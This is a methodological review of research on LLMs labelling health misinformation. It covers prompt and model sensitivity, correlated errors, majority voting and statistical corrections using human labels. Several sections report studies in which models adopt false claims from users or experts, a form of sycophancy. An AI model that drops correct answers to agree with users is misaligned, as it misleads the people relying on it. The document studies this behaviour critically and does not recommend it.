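An endorsement combines authority with certainty, but Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions of the kind used in medical exams, 1,273 of them from the MedQA dataset, and added a misleading opinion to each. In the assertive version, other physicians had "ruled out" the correct answer, while in the hedged version they thought the answer "might not be" that one. The prompt described the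 physicians as either experts or novices, and the model as either a medical assistant or a medical expert.

Assertive wording reduced accuracy the most, and experts' opinions reduced it more than novices' did. The five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were initially more accurate than the three open models but lost more accuracy. GPT-4o was the most susceptible. Lim and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences had made the commercial models more inclined to agree.

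Their prompts allow a simpler explanation. Each prompt gave the physicians' opinion and then instructed the model to choose the correct answer "accordingly", which could be read as an instruction to agree with the physicians. The commercial models may have lost more accuracy partly because they follow instructions better. The open models, all with 8 billion parameters, also had less accuracy to lose. The role prompts in the Haupt study had a similar problem with wording.

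Some of the open models improved when the prompt included a misleading opinion. This looks like anchoring, a tendency to settle on whatever answer the prompt has just mentioned. Every misleading opinion named the correct option in order to reject it, so a model that simply repeated the name would have been right every time. In one published example, the model had to pick which of five drugs was *not* likely to be causing a man's nipple discharge. The prompt said that experts had ruled out bromocriptine, the correct answer. Llama 3 answered "bromocriptine", then wrote that it needed to find another option.

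Lim and colleagues attribute such cases to confused reasoning rather than better medical knowledge, which seems right. But the example has another flaw. "Ruled out bromocriptine" could mean that the experts had ruled it out as the cause, which would make their opinion a useful hint. A better check for anchoring would have physicians reject one of the wrong options. A model that understood the opinion would avoid that option, while a model that anchors would choose it more often.

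The study's supplement also lists the prompts with the tone labels reversed, with "ruled out" labeled as hedged and "might not be" as assertive. This is probably a mistake in the table, but if the same mistake affected the analysis, the main finding about tone would be backwards.

Researchers disagree about how much the source of a claim matters. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Anagnostidis and Bulian found in 2024 that both authority and stated confidence affected how far models went along with a claim. Wang and colleagues, however, found in 2025 that users' opinions could override a model's knowledge whatever expertise the user claimed, and that "I think" had more effect than attributing the opinion to someone else.

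### Nineteen ways to state a false belief

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, made the most systematic comparison of wordings. They took 3,462 facts, wrote a false version of each, and stated it in 19 ways. After each statement, they asked the model two separate questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. They counted the false statement as accepted only if the model answered "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so that a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" wouldn't count as acceptance. They excluded facts the model got wrong without the false statement.

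Their measure was the context-following rate:

context-following rate = answers that follow the false statement / (answers that follow it + answers that keep to the correct fact)

They then ranked the 19 forms for each of 16 open models and tested whether a form's average rank differed from what chance would produce. These are some of the results:

| Form | Example | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
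| Authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London. | More persuasive |
| Formal tone | The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London. | More persuasive |
| Command | Remember that London is the capital of France. | More persuasive |
| Strong certainty | The capital of France is definitely London. | No significant difference |
| Weak certainty | The capital of France might be London. | Less persuasive |
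| Someone else's belief | My brother believes the capital of France is London. | Less persuasive |

"Might" made a claim less persuasive, but "definitely" did not make it significantly more so. Hedging may therefore matter more than emphasis. The result for authority agrees with Omar's and Lim's findings. Emotional appeals were more persuasive than chance here but lowered acceptance in the Omar study. The two studies used different models and questions, so it's hard to say why the results differ.

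Some of these differences are reasonable responses to the wording. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true, and it gives the model little reason to change its answer. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive forms, but a model that then answers "yes" may only be following the stated premise. The facts tested were general rather than medical, and the models had between 1 and 30 billion parameters. In two of the three model families, larger models accepted fewer false statements.

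### Questions that assume the answer

People can also introduce a false claim by asking a question that takes it for granted. Kaur and colleagues tested this with 1,945 health claims, including one that vegetarians are unaffected by COVID-19. They phrased each claim as a neutral question, a tentative belief, something the user had read in a study, and two kinds of request for a document supporting it.

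For ChatGPT, the published percentages allow a signal detection calculation. Here d′ measures how well the model told true claims from false ones, and a lower c means it agreed more readily:

| Wording | Agreed with true claims | Agreed with false claims | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 72% | 26% | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| "I read a study about" the claim | 81% | 32% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| The same, with a request for a report "validating it" | 90% | 52% | 1.2 | −0.7 |

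The leading wording made ChatGPT agree with more claims of both kinds, but its ability to tell them apart hardly changed. Its overall accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 61.7% between the first two rows. This pattern is expected when wording moves the model's threshold for agreeing. The last row is weaker evidence, because a model that writes a one-sided report on request may simply be doing the task. Bing Copilot, which could consult web pages, was much less affected. These are 2023 models.

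Kaur and colleagues' results are somewhat less certain because they used GPT-3.5 to decide whether each answer agreed with the claim, and they acknowledge that it was less reliable when an answer wavered. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often give such answers, mixing a correction with affirmative or indirect phrasing, in all five languages it tested. A fixed label set avoids this problem.

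Evidence in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (Zuccon and Koopman, 2023) gives more detail on the CSIRO test described earlier, in which ChatGPT's accuracy on treatment questions fell from 80% to 63% when the prompt included a web page arguing for or against the treatment. ChatGPT tended to adopt the page's position even though the prompt told it to use its own knowledge as well. About half of the wrong answers were to questions it had answered correctly without the page. Pages on the same side could have very different effects, which suggests that something besides their position mattered, but Zuccon and Koopman did not analyse what. The 17-point drop is only approximate, because the 80% covers 100 questions and the 63% covers 35 of them.

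Some false assumptions are easier to miss. In one question from *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a person says their aunt has no symptoms and has decided to skip cervical screening, then asks which other screenings she could focus on. The question wrongly implies that someone without symptoms doesn't need the test. None of the models fully corrected more than 30% of the 585 false assumptions in the dataset. That figure is a poor guide to how models handle ordinary questions, because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions whose false assumptions a model had already failed to correct.

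It is also weak evidence of how models label claims. A model may answer a question without correcting its false assumption, yet recognise the assumption as false when asked about it directly. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models complied with illogical medical requests even when they had the knowledge to see what was wrong. Because a labelling prompt asks about the claim directly, a model probably mislabels posts less often than it fails to correct users in conversation.

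### Anxious patients and persistent persuaders

Patients' messages are more like social media posts than exam questions are. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues rewrote patients' questions, some of them from Reddit, in an uncertain or "colorful" (more dramatic) tone while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They then asked four models for advice and recorded, among other things, whether the models recommended managing the problem at home.

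Repeating the original message also changed some of the advice, so the researchers subtracted that run-to-run variation. Beyond it, the dramatic tone changed the home-care advice in 12.9% of cases and the uncertain tone in 9.8%. Changes unrelated to tone also had an effect, with extra spaces changing the advice in 6.4% of cases and writing everything in lower case in 6.0%, so only part of the effect of the rewritten messages can be due to tone. A small Llama model rewrote the messages and may have introduced other differences, although the researchers checked its work by hand.

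The dramatic messages also made the models 6.5 percentage points more likely to recommend less care. The uncertain messages increased the likelihood by 3.0 points, slightly less than the extra spaces did. Overall accuracy did not change.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, sent six models up to four rounds of persuasive messages and counted how often a correct answer became a wrong one. On average, the models kept their correct answers on 18% of medical questions, compared with 43.5% of general factual ones. The models may have been less sure of the medical answers from the start, since Huang and colleagues used only GPT-4o's confidence to remove doubtful questions.

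Tone and authority had no consistent effect. On the medical questions, presenting the persuader as a supervisor lowered Llama 3.3 70B's resistance from 12.7% to 2.4%, but raised Mistral 7B's from 4.7% to 21.4%. Polite messages lowered GPT-4o mini's resistance and raised Mistral's. Questions that a model got wrong from the start count as resistance, so a framing that lowered initial accuracy could appear to increase resistance.

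### Confident and hedged posts in labelling

A labelling prompt doesn't present the post as the user's own view. Whether that reduces the post's influence on the label depends on why models go along with false claims. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sets out two possibilities. A model may be trying to please the user, in which case a stranger's post should have less influence. Or it may be swayed by any new information in the prompt, whatever its source, in which case a confident post could affect its own label. The weak effect of "My brother believes" in the Du experiment is mildly reassuring, because a post in a labelling prompt is also somebody else's belief.

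On balance, these experiments make it plausible that a model would judge an assertive post more leniently than a hedged post about the same claim. But it could also judge the assertive post more harshly. The detector in *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) uses the proportion of words such as "definitely" and "surely" in a post as one input. If false posts contain more of these words, a language model could also have learned to treat certainty as a sign that a post is false.

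None of the experiments in this section tested the question directly, by having a model label assertive and hedged versions of the same post. Omar and colleagues come closest, but they changed the endorsement in the prompt and left the post alone. A direct test would need care, because hedging often changes the claim. "This drug might help" can be true when "this drug works" is false, and a careful coder would then give them different labels. The flu-shot myth avoids this problem, since injected flu vaccines cannot cause flu at all:

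| Post | Correct label under "false by current medical evidence" |
|---|---|
| Flu shots give you the flu. | Misinformation |
| Flu shots definitely give you the flu. | Misinformation |
| Flu shots might give you the flu. | Misinformation, because even the possibility is false |
| I've heard flu shots give you the flu. | Depends on whether implied claims count |
| My doctor says flu shots give you the flu. | Depends on whether implied claims count |

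If a model flagged the third post but not the second, its error would depend on the writer's confidence. The test would also need true claims in the same five forms. If "definitely" reduced flags on true and false claims alike, it would have shifted the model's threshold for flagging, and a researcher comparing confident writers with hesitant ones could mistake that shift for a difference in how often the writers are wrong.

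## Why models disagree about the same health claim

Switching to another model can change a published percentage more than rewording the prompt does. When Bolduc and colleagues asked the same short question about the same health news releases, GPT-4 labelled about 10% of them fake and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 83%. Such gaps can arise in several ways, which these invented shares of posts flagged as misinformation illustrate:

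| | Model A, neutral prompt | Model A, alarmed prompt | Model B, neutral prompt | Model B, alarmed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B is stricter | 30% | 42% | 45% | 57% |
| The models err on different posts | 30% | 42% | 30% | 42% |
| The prompt moves them in opposite directions | 30% | 42% | 34% | 26% |

A stricter model needs less evidence before it flags a post. Here B's flagging rate is 15 percentage points higher than A's under both prompts, so a researcher using A and another using B would report different rates but the same effect from the alarmed sentence.

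Two models can produce identical percentages even when they mislabel different posts, and so can two prompts. Only comparing the labels post by post would reveal the disagreement.

To test whether a prompt affects two models differently, a researcher can calculate each model's net shift, the change in the percentage of posts it flags, on the same posts and subtract one from the other. Suppose adding an alarmed sentence to the prompt makes model A newly flag 28 of 200 posts and stop flagging 4, while model B newly flags 6 and stops flagging 22. The net shifts are +12 and −8 points, a difference of 20. If no post changed its label in both models, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 13 to 27 points. Averaging the two models would show a shift of only 2 points and hide the fact that they moved in opposite directions.

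If a wording change shifts two models' labels in opposite directions, that is better evidence that the models respond to it differently than if it shifts both in the same direction by different amounts. A model that scores many posts near the cutoff between labels will change more labels than a model that scores few posts there, even if the wording moves both models' scores by the same amount.

A borrowed prompt can correct the percentage of posts one model flags but make another model's percentage less accurate, because the same wording can shift the two in opposite directions. If human coders flag 42% of the posts, adding the alarmed sentence would bring model A's percentage to exactly 42% but double model B's error from 8 to 16 percentage points.

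### Stricter and more lenient models

Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, used GPT-5.4-nano to label screenshots from TikTok searches about breast cancer. They also gave two other models the identical prompt and screenshots. For the 50 videos with human labels, the published scores imply these counts:

| | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | Accuracy |
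|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 19 | | | |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 19 | 16 | 3 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13 | 13 | 6 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13 | 12 | 7 | 84% |

The two GPT models were equally accurate, yet one labeled 38% of the videos as misinformation and the other 26%. The difference is only six videos, and we can't tell from one prompt whether it would persist with others. The 21.8% misinformation rate that the researchers report for all cancer-related results would probably have been lower with GPT-5.4-mini. Their main finding depends less on the choice of model. Searches for alternative medicine returned about 54% misinformation, compared with 6% to 7% for clinical searches, and a difference in how strictly models classify videos is unlikely to create a gap that large on its own.

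A model's strictness can also determine which findings are statistically significant. In *Dharma, Data and Deception* (Munir, Kandala and colleagues, 2026), six models marked persuasive tactics in 100 YouTube transcripts that promoted or debunked cow urine as a remedy. With the same prompt, GPT-5 marked 19.9 tactics per transcript and GPT-4o marked 3.3. Human annotators accepted about 90% of the tags from each, but they judged only tags that a model had proposed, so the acceptance rates don't show how many tactics GPT-4o missed.

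In GPT-5's labels, promoters used significantly more appeals to effectiveness, tradition and action than debunkers did, but debunkers did not use significantly more appeals to authority, rebuttals and scientific jargon. In GPT-4o's labels, the second difference was significant and the first was not. Jargon may explain part of this disagreement. The researchers counted it as a debunkers' tactic, but their pooled figures show more than twice as much of it in promoting videos, and GPT-5 marked far more jargon than any other model did.

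A model can also be strict about one label and lenient about another. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* compares three models from 2024 on 1,600 Facebook and Twitter messages about HPV vaccination and heated tobacco products, which heat tobacco without burning it. Half the messages opposed health advice and half supported it. Each model labelled every message 20 times, for 96,000 responses. The researchers repeatedly drew three responses at random and took the majority, which reduces the effect of run-to-run variation. They later added 400 neutral messages. For HPV vaccination, the percentages of correct labels were:

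| Model | Facebook: against | Facebook: for | Facebook: neutral | Twitter: against | Twitter: for | Twitter: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 98 | 92 | 31 | 90 | 95 | 39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93 | 84 | 49 | 83 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92 | 68 | 66 | 86 | 70 | 67 |

Llama 3 was the most accurate on messages that took a side and the least accurate on neutral ones, probably because it readily assigned a side. The better model therefore depends on the share of neutral messages. If supporters and opponents are equally common on Facebook, Gemini becomes more accurate than Llama once more than about 30% of messages are neutral. Most of the vaccine tweets that Espinosa and Salathé studied were neutral.

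The models could even disagree about which side is larger. In a set of tweets split equally between support and opposition, Gemini would label more tweets as opposition and Llama would label more as support, since most of their errors were labelling supportive or opposing tweets neutral.

Accuracy on tobacco messages that took a side was usually lower, but GPT-4 Turbo labelled 79% of neutral tobacco tweets correctly, compared with 44% of neutral HPV tweets. Its accuracy on vaccine posts would therefore have been a poor guide to its accuracy on tobacco posts.

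### Equal scores, different posts

*Beyond Binary Detection*, the Reddit cancer study, used two of the 21 models it had tested to label all 133,813 posts. GPT-4o with one example per category had an F1 of 0.891, and Gemini 3.0 Flash with five had 0.893. Both caught 98% of the misinformation in the test set. On the full collection, GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts and Gemini flagged 3,680, but only 1,730 posts were on both lists, or 35% of the 4,883 that at least one model flagged.

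Because misinformation was rare, the models still agreed on 97.6% of all posts, nearly always that a post was harmless, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to only 0.51. The researchers kept the posts that both models flagged, which made up 1.3% of the collection. Keeping every post that either model flagged would have raised this to 3.6%. The researchers warn against treating 1.3% as the true rate of misinformation.

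The test set gave little warning of this disagreement, probably because so few of its posts were borderline.

*RELIANCE* by Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) is a collection of 409 statements from TikTok videos about pregnancy and the period after birth, which clinicians labelled for accuracy and harm. GPT-4o mini judged the accuracy of 80.2% of the statements correctly, and MedGemma 27B, a medical model, 80.3%. With these scores, the two models could disagree on anywhere from almost none of the statements to nearly 40% of them, depending on how much their errors overlap.

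The researchers measured how much the models disagreed using Hamming distance, the number of items on which two sets of labels differ. Dividing that number by the total number of items gives the equivalent of a flip rate, but between two models instead of two prompts. They concluded that the models differed considerably and that anyone combining several should choose them carefully.

### Prompts that suit one model

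In the Bolduc study, the share of news releases that GPT-4 labelled fake rose from 2% to 29% when the researchers added the experts' reasons to their ten criteria, while Gemini's share fell from 52% to 46%. Both models became more accurate. Opposite shifts are therefore not always a bad sign, since a clearer standard should make a model that flags too little flag more, and one that flags too much flag less. Researchers need human labels to tell whether that has happened.

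The same prompt change can also affect one model much more than another. In the Reddit cancer study, GPT-4.1-nano flagged about 13 percentage points more of the test posts when the prompt gave two examples per category instead of one, while GPT-5-nano's share barely changed. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports that putting several tasks in one prompt made the smallest model much less likely to mark a feature as present, whether or not it was, and affected larger models less.

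Direct tests of using one model's prompt on another come from outside health research. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised prompts for 11 models to judge whether one statement follows from another, then tried each prompt on the other models. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. About 10% of individual answers differed from those the model gave with its original prompt, although some of that difference could be run-to-run variation.

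A prompt developed for one model can also help another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a weaker model's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%. But the benefit depended on the pair of models, so researchers should retest a prompt if they switch models or their provider replaces one.

### Translation as a limit case

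Translation changes a claim's wording but aims to preserve its meaning. In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) tested seven models in 21 languages on 1,975 nutrition and health claims from British and EU registers, translating both the claims and the instructions. Accuracy was about 97% in English, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian.

These figures can't show that the models were worse at telling true claims from false ones in Persian, because regulators had authorised every claim in this part of the study. Accuracy here is the share of claims that the models called "supported", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. The models may have known less in Persian, or they may have needed more evidence before answering "supported". The translations could also have altered some claims. Garg and Fetzer translated them back into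 English and found high similarity scores, but these scores can miss small changes, such as "may help" becoming "helps".

A second part of the study used 9,088 true and false public health claims in English. Error rates ranged from about 28% to 44% depending on the model. This gap was wider than the one between English and Persian, though the two were measured on different claims. Answering "true" every time would probably have been more accurate than the weakest model, which was right about 56% of the time, because roughly 63% of the true-or-false claims in the source collection are true.

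### Does agreement show that a label is correct?

When several models give the same label, it is tempting to treat that label as correct. How far this is justified depends on how many errors the models share. Suppose two models each label 80 posts out of 100 correctly:

| Posts both models get wrong | Posts they agree on | Share of agreed labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 68 | 94% |
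| 10 | 80 | 88% |
| 20 (identical errors) | 100 | 80% |

At a given accuracy, the more often two models agree, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a label is correct. If they make identical errors, the second model adds no information.

In the Reddit cancer study, four models unanimously flagged 200 of the 400 posts that clinicians then labelled. The clinicians found misinformation in only 161 of the 400, so they did not confirm at least 39 of the 200 unanimous flags, or nearly one in five. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash later repeated many of the same errors. The published rates imply that each wrongly flagged about 40 test posts, and that 37 of these were the same.

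More recent models show a similar pattern on another subject. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classify why pupils had made mistakes in 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring. Pairs of models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) but less with the final human labels (0.52 to 0.60). In one extract, the recording cut off before the pupil finished. The human coders judged there was too little evidence for a diagnosis, while all three models diagnosed a gap in the pupil's understanding. The human labels are also open to doubt, since the two coders initially disagreed on 29 extracts and the researchers had deliberately included many difficult ones.

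Models also share errors on tasks other than labelling. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When misinformation labelling uses only two labels, two wrong models always agree, so the useful measure is how often both are wrong.

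One likely cause is that developers train their models on much of the same public text. If a false health claim is common in that text and rebuttals are rare, several models may learn to classify it as true. Kim and colleagues did not examine the training data, so their results fit this explanation without proving it. The models in a labelling project also share a prompt. If its definition is unclear about whether implied claims count, all of them may make the same mistake about posts like the earlier flu-shot example.

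### What a majority vote can fix

Voting works well against errors that are unrelated, such as the random differences between repeated runs. It works less well when the voters tend to be wrong about the same items. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

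If the correlation between voters' errors is 0.3, eight votes count as about 2.6 independent votes, and a thousand count as only about 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote, which stops shrinking as voters are added if their errors stay correlated.

A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which one. In the tutoring study, the majority label also agreed with the human labels slightly less (kappa 0.57) than Gemini's labels did.

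For the pregnancy videos, Balloli and colleagues selected Gemini 2.5 Flash, MedGemma 27B and Qwen3 14B as the best group of three. GPT-4o mini was more accurate than Qwen on single statements, so Qwen may have been chosen because its errors differed from those of the other two models. The paper doesn't report the group's accuracy. Given the three models' separate scores, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent, compared with 87% for Gemini alone. If their errors overlapped in the worst possible way, the vote would be right only 72% of the time.

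A majority vote also can't correct a threshold that most of the models share. In the breast cancer study, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini agreed on 96% of videos, so they would nearly always outvote GPT-5.4-nano, the only one of the three that flagged as many videos as the human coders did. Requiring all three models to flag a video would reduce the number flagged further, while accepting a flag from any one model would increase it.

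Disagreement between models can be more useful than their majority label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares 13 models with human coders on texts from 14 political science studies and finds that the models disagreed most about texts that also divided the coders. The researchers suggest using these disagreements to choose texts for human review and to find gaps in the coding instructions. This would help reviewers find ambiguous posts, but it would have missed the cancer posts that four models all flagged and the clinicians did not, so people also need to check some of the labels that models agree on.

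## What prompt sensitivity does to research findings, and what repairs it

Rather than individual labels, health researchers usually publish a percentage, a comparison between groups or periods, or a regression, and wrong labels affect each of these differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that label errors can make p-values too small as well as too large, so researchers can't assume that imperfect labels only make real effects harder to find.

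### How label errors reach a result

A percentage is wrong when the two kinds of error don't cancel. If p is the true share of misinformation, then:

reported share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

In the earlier example of 200 posts, half of which were false, the neutral prompt reported 45% and the suspicious one 57.5%.

A comparison between two groups is safer, provided the model makes errors at the same rates in both:

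reported difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The multiplier is 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70 for the neutral prompt and 0.90 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.65 for the suspicious one. Suppose 30% of the posts in group A are misinformation and 50% of those in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Neutral prompt | 31% | 45% | 14 points |
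| Suspicious prompt | 44.5% | 57.5% | 13 points |
| Neutral prompt, catching only half of B's misinformation | 31% | 30% | −1 point |

Switching prompts moves both percentages by about 13 points but barely changes the difference between them. In the last row, the model's errors depend on the group, and the group with far more misinformation appears to have slightly less. This could happen if people in group B wrote more confidently and the model was less likely to flag confident posts as misinformation.

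Prompt wording can cause such errors too. Changing the prompt mostly changes the labels of borderline posts. If one group posts ambiguous anecdotes and the other posts blatant hoaxes, adding a sentence with an alarmed tone to the prompt will raise the percentage of flagged posts more for the first group.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. The reported difference between two equal-sized groups could be off by up to 10 percentage points, enough to reverse a true difference of 5 points.

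A regression has the same weakness. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, explain that its estimates are unbiased only if the errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. They simulated 10,000 patients' records, in which a new drug multiplied the odds of a side effect by 2.7, and had three imaginary labellers mark whether each record mentioned it:

| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated odds ratio |
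|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% without it | 93.6% | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% without it | 93.8% | 4.2 |

Random errors pulled the estimate towards 1, which would mean no effect. The two more accurate labellers gave worse estimates, one making the drug look much safer than it was and the other much more dangerous.

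Yang and Wang also repeated two published analyses with labels from different models. In a trial of a reading programme, human graders' scores for children's essays had given an effect size of 0.44. Scores from eight models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, all statistically significant. The model that agreed best with the human graders did not produce the largest effect. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some models reproduced the finding that officials tended to get credit for good economic news, while labels from others suggested that officials tended to get blamed for bad news.

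### How often the conclusion changes

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 published datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The tasks included labelling stance, hate speech and COVID-19 misinformation.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "texts in this group get this label more often than texts in that group". One asked whether tweets containing the word "Trump" were more likely to present content moderation as a problem. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and another for each combination of model and prompt, about 1.4 million in all. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels:

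- showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false positive);
- showed no significant difference where the human labels did (a missed effect);
- showed a significant difference in the opposite direction (a reversal).

For GPT-4o, the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%. Baumann and colleagues add the three and divide by two to get 31%, the share of a researcher's conclusions that would be wrong if half of their hypotheses were true. The other strongest models they tested had about the same rate, while the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, had a rate of about 50%. Random labels would give 53%.

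Random labels would produce false positives only 8% of the time, because random errors seldom correlate with the groups being compared. GPT-4o's much higher rate suggests that many of its errors did. Even when its labels showed a real effect in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 40% on average.

For COVID-19 misinformation, using a stronger model did not reduce the share of wrong conclusions. It was between 34% and 40% for every model, including 39% for GPT-4o and 35% for the smallest Llama model.

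The 31% figure may overstate the danger for an ordinary project. A p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's labels counts as a missed effect, even though the two estimates may be nearly identical. Baumann and colleagues tested whether the estimates themselves differed, and found a significant difference in only 61% of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions. But they also found one in 28% of its correct conclusions, so two analyses can match on significance and still differ in effect size.

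More than half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts automatically, by length, at random or by whether they contained a certain word. The keyword splits may be especially prone to group-related errors because a model can easily associate a word with a label. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made labelling easier than it would be in practice.

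### Why prompts matter little on average but still let researchers choose a result

A researcher who tries several models and prompts can also pick the result they like. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive for 94.4% of hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. With only the seven strongest models, these figures were 69.7%, 68.1% and about 20%.

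These numbers partly reflect how many attempts were made. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 attempts, and 90 independent tests with the usual 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The problem is still serious, because a researcher can try another prompt in minutes and readers see only the prompt that was reported.

The same study found that prompt design explained less than 1% of the explained variance in whether a conclusion was wrong. This seems to contradict the 94.4%, but the two figures answer different questions. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, none of them true, and five prompts, each of which produces a false positive for a different two:

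| Prompt | False positives | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypotheses 1 and 2 | 20% |
| 2 | Hypotheses 3 and 4 | 20% |
| 3 | Hypotheses 5 and 6 | 20% |
| 4 | Hypotheses 7 and 8 | 20% |
| 5 | Hypotheses 9 and 10 | 20% |

All five prompts are equally reliable and the choice of prompt explains 0% of the variance, so knowing which one a researcher used doesn't help predict errors. But a researcher who wants a false positive can find one for every hypothesis.

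The "less than 1%" also covers only two prompt features, whether the prompt included examples and whether it was detailed or short. The regression had no separate term for each paraphrase, and if a prompt changed accuracy, the regression attributed the resulting effect to accuracy rather than to the prompt. A model's F1 differed by more than 10 points on average between its best and worst prompts. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation, so effects specific to one prompt and one hypothesis could account for much of the rest.

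The finding means that researchers can't expect to avoid wrong conclusions just by adding examples or detail to the prompt. But the 94.4% comes from changing the model and the prompt together, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone.

### Correcting a percentage with human labels

A researcher can remove the bias from a percentage without finding a perfect prompt. They have people label a random sample of the posts, measure how far the model is off on average, and adjust:

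corrected share = model's share in all posts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Each label is 1 for misinformation and 0 for anything else. Suppose there are 10,000 posts, people label 400 of them correctly, and the true share is 50%. On average, the neutral and suspicious prompts would give:

| | Neutral prompt | Suspicious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share in 10,000 posts | 45% | 57.5% |
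| Sampled posts flagged only by people | 40 | 20 |
| Sampled posts flagged only by the model | 20 | 50 |
| Correction | +5 points | −7.5 points |
| Corrected share | 50% | 50% |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |

The two prompts' estimates differed by 12.5 points before the correction and are the same on average after it. They still vary slightly from sample to sample, and the standard error measures that variation. The better prompt's only remaining advantage is a more precise estimate.

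With the 400 human labels alone, the standard error would be 2.5 points. Matching the precision of the corrected estimates without the model would take about 635 human labels for the neutral prompt and 560 for the suspicious one, so the model saves labelling roughly 160 to 235 posts. The gain from 10,000 machine labels is modest because the human sample still contributes nearly all of the uncertainty.

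When misinformation is rare, the correction can make things worse. With the error rates from the Haupt study and a true share of 5%, most of the model's flags would be false alarms. The corrected percentage would have a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the human labels alone. The solution is to give the model's labels less weight:

corrected share = w × model's share + average of (human label − w × model label)

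With w = 1 this is the earlier formula, and with w = 0 it ignores the model.

### Corrections for comparisons and regressions

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced, extends this correction to regressions. The researcher replaces each label with an adjusted one:

adjusted label = model label + (human label − model label) / probability of sampling the post

Posts outside the human sample keep the model's label. With 400 posts sampled from 10,000, each post has a 0.04 probability of being sampled. A sampled post that the model passed and a person flagged gets 0 + 1 / 0.04 = 25, and one with the opposite error gets 1 − 25 = −24. These values are large because each sampled error stands in for about 25 similar errors among all the posts, and they make no sense as labels for single posts. For the neutral prompt, the adjusted labels average exactly 50%.

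The researcher then runs the regression on the adjusted labels. The full method also starts by using the human labels to improve the model's predictions, with training and prediction done on separate parts of the data. The method works however biased the model is, as long as every post had a known, non-zero chance of being selected for human labeling. Picking interesting posts by hand would break that condition.

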